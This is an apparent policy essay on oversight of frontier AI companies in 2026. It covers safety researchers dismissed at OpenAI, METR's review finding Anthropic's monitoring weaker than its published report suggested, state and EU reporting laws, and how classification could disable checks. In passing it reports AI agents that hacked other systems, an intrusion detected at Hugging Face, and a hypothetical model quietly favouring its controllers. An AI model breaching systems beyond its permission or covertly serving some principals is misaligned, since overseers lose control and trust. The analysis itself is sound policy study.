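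The frontier lab employees' open letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and signing it took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signers (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is good evidence that concern reached the top of the companies, but it does not show what happens to an employee whose managers disagree.

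Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, acted alone. He left Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators who had disagreed about AI behind the same bill. He was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI bills on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon got politicians' attention far faster than Ellsberg had, partly because he could publish his warning himself. He gave up his job but did not risk an espionage charge, because he was not disclosing classified information.

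### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

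The researchers gave a very different account of the dismissals in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

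Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what they shared. A company can have a fair rule about confidential information and still enforce it most strictly against critics. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, had written to Altman on 9 September about reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Whatever the motive, other employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal. The three said they feared that people at OpenAI would stop disagreeing openly.

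In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect them if they talk to a private evaluator such as METR.

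### What an evaluator learned from withheld evidence

Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR published a review of that claim on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

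METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. An independent evaluator corrected this impression in about three months, rather than decades. But Anthropic had chosen to give METR this access, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may lose its access, as the dispute at OpenAI suggests.

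### State and European laws

Some governments now require what companies used to do voluntarily. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is very small for companies of that size. An Illinois law signed in July is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

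These deadlines are the clearest improvement on the Cold War record. If a state had required telegraph companies to report the copying of telegrams within 15 days, SHAMROCK might have ended within a month. But the laws cover accidents and safety practices, and none requires a company to report a security agency's request to change a model.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law does not cover tests like these because it exempts research.

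The Commission does not answer to Washington, and American officials cannot dismiss its staff or withdraw their clearances. It has power over American companies only because they want European customers, so it would have little influence over a model that a company built solely for the US government.

### Whether the checks survive classification

Most of these checks begin when an outsider learns something, so secrecy can disable them without anyone repealing a law. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's restructuring agreements let its nonprofit's safety committee require the company to reduce risks, and state attorneys general monitor whether the company keeps its promises. The attorneys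 general could do little about a classified project if they could not see its files.

Judges can read secret evidence but do not always ask to. In 1948 an air force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians killed in the crash sought the accident report. The air force said releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. A daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment. Courts still use the rule from that case to exclude secret evidence, which sometimes ends a lawsuit.

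Congressional committees keep their access when a programme is secret, but lose much of their ability to object. In May 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not reveal the interpretation. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to reporters. Snowden has lived in Russia ever since to avoid prosecution.

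METR's review suggests a partial solution in which evaluators with clearances could see everything and then publish their conclusions without the secret details, much as the physicists led by Sidney Drell did for nuclear weapons in 1990. This works only if the agency under review cannot choose the evaluators, edit their conclusions or withdraw their clearances afterwards. Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving unwelcome advice, so the law would need to guarantee the evaluators' independence.

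Physical evidence is harder to keep secret. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion regardless of OpenAI's secrecy policy, and a secret government model that escaped might leave similar traces. Outsiders would learn of such a failure only after it had done some damage. But they might never notice a model that quietly favoured the officials who controlled it.

### When checks protect a reckless company

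Courts and free speech rules protect whoever the government acts against, even a company it ought to stop. If OpenAI had refused to shut down its agents in July, a 55-day court case would have been far too slow. A company could also claim, as Anthropic did with good reason, that officials were punishing it for its opinions. The steel companies could afford to hire John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate, to argue their case, and the AI companies are much richer.

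The steel ruling also had a downside. The workers struck for 53 days and settled on nearly the same terms their union had proposed four months earlier. An AI company that kept training a dangerous model for 53 days might do harm that no settlement could undo.

This argument strongly supports letting officials act before a judge rules, but it does little to justify letting them act without review. American aviation law combines immediate action with later review. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian agency, can immediately ground an airline. The airline can appeal to a separate board, which must decide within 60 days.

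A stop order for AI could likewise take effect immediately and expire unless an independent body with access to the evidence upheld it. Officials would have to give the company their reasons and later publish them without the dangerous details. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no reasons in its June letter. Officials might still use such an order to hurt a company, since even one that won its appeal after 60 days would have lost about as much time as passed between two of OpenAI's model releases in 2026.
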